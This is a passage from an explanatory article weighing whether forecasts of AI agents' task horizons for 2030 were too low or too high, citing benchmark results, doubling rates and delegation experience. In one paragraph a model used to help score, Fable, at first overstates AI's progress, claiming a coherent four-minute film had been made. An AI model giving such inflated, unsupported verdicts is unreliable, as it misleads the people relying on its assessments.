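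Old scores can also mislead. The Remote Labor Index result of 2.5% was 13 months old when the best agent reached 41.3%, so it was out of date by late 2026. Sometimes a result is out of date within a month. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* after several months of play, and in June Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours.

AI can help search for evidence, but its verdicts need checking. Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two models, Fable and Sol. Fable at first judged that AI had already made a coherent four-minute film with two characters. When Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

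### Too low or too high?

The strongest argument that the projections were too low is how fast agents are improving in the weaker domains. For work done through a screen, their horizon was roughly 65 minutes in September 2026, which is 4.5 doublings short of 24 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every four to five months, agents would reach 24 hours between March and July 2028. Even at METR's old rate of seven months per doubling, they would do so in the spring of 2029, a year before Steinhardt's date. Freelance projects need fewer than two more doublings. On this view, other domains will follow the same path as software, and nearly all the open rows of the scorecard will close as "too low".

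The reply to this argument is that nobody has a growth rate for judgment tasks, the domain most likely to make progress fall short of the projection. The freelance result also depends heavily on one model, and the time horizons for screen tasks are probably too long. The argument is fairly convincing for work that a program can check or a client can accept at a glance, but much less convincing for a research plan.

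By contrast, the best argument that the projections were too high is how little people can delegate in practice. Steinhardt asked when anyone could delegate complex tasks, and no model met the standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own work. Cotra had expected a ready-made agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping before agents could handle hour-long programming tasks. By early 2025, the programming had come first, and agents were still of almost no use to Cotra personally. In August 2026, Cotra thought AI was very far from planning a wedding for 100 guests, and blamed agents' poor reliability and judgment. If agents that do well on tests still can't work unsupervised, the projection of several days of autonomy by 2030 could prove too optimistic.

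Most of this evidence concerns deadlines that haven't arrived, so it can't yet show that a forecast for 2030 was too high. The lack of consumer products is also a poor measure of task length, since a company may hold back an agent that can book flights if it sometimes books the wrong one. Cotra told Kokotajlo that the missing assistants were at least some evidence for slower progress. Kokotajlo called that reasonable, but added that in 2021 he had forecast useful assistants for around the start of 2026, and superintelligence only a year or two later. They disagree about how useful AI must become to most people before it can automate research, and the projections in hours and days can't settle that.
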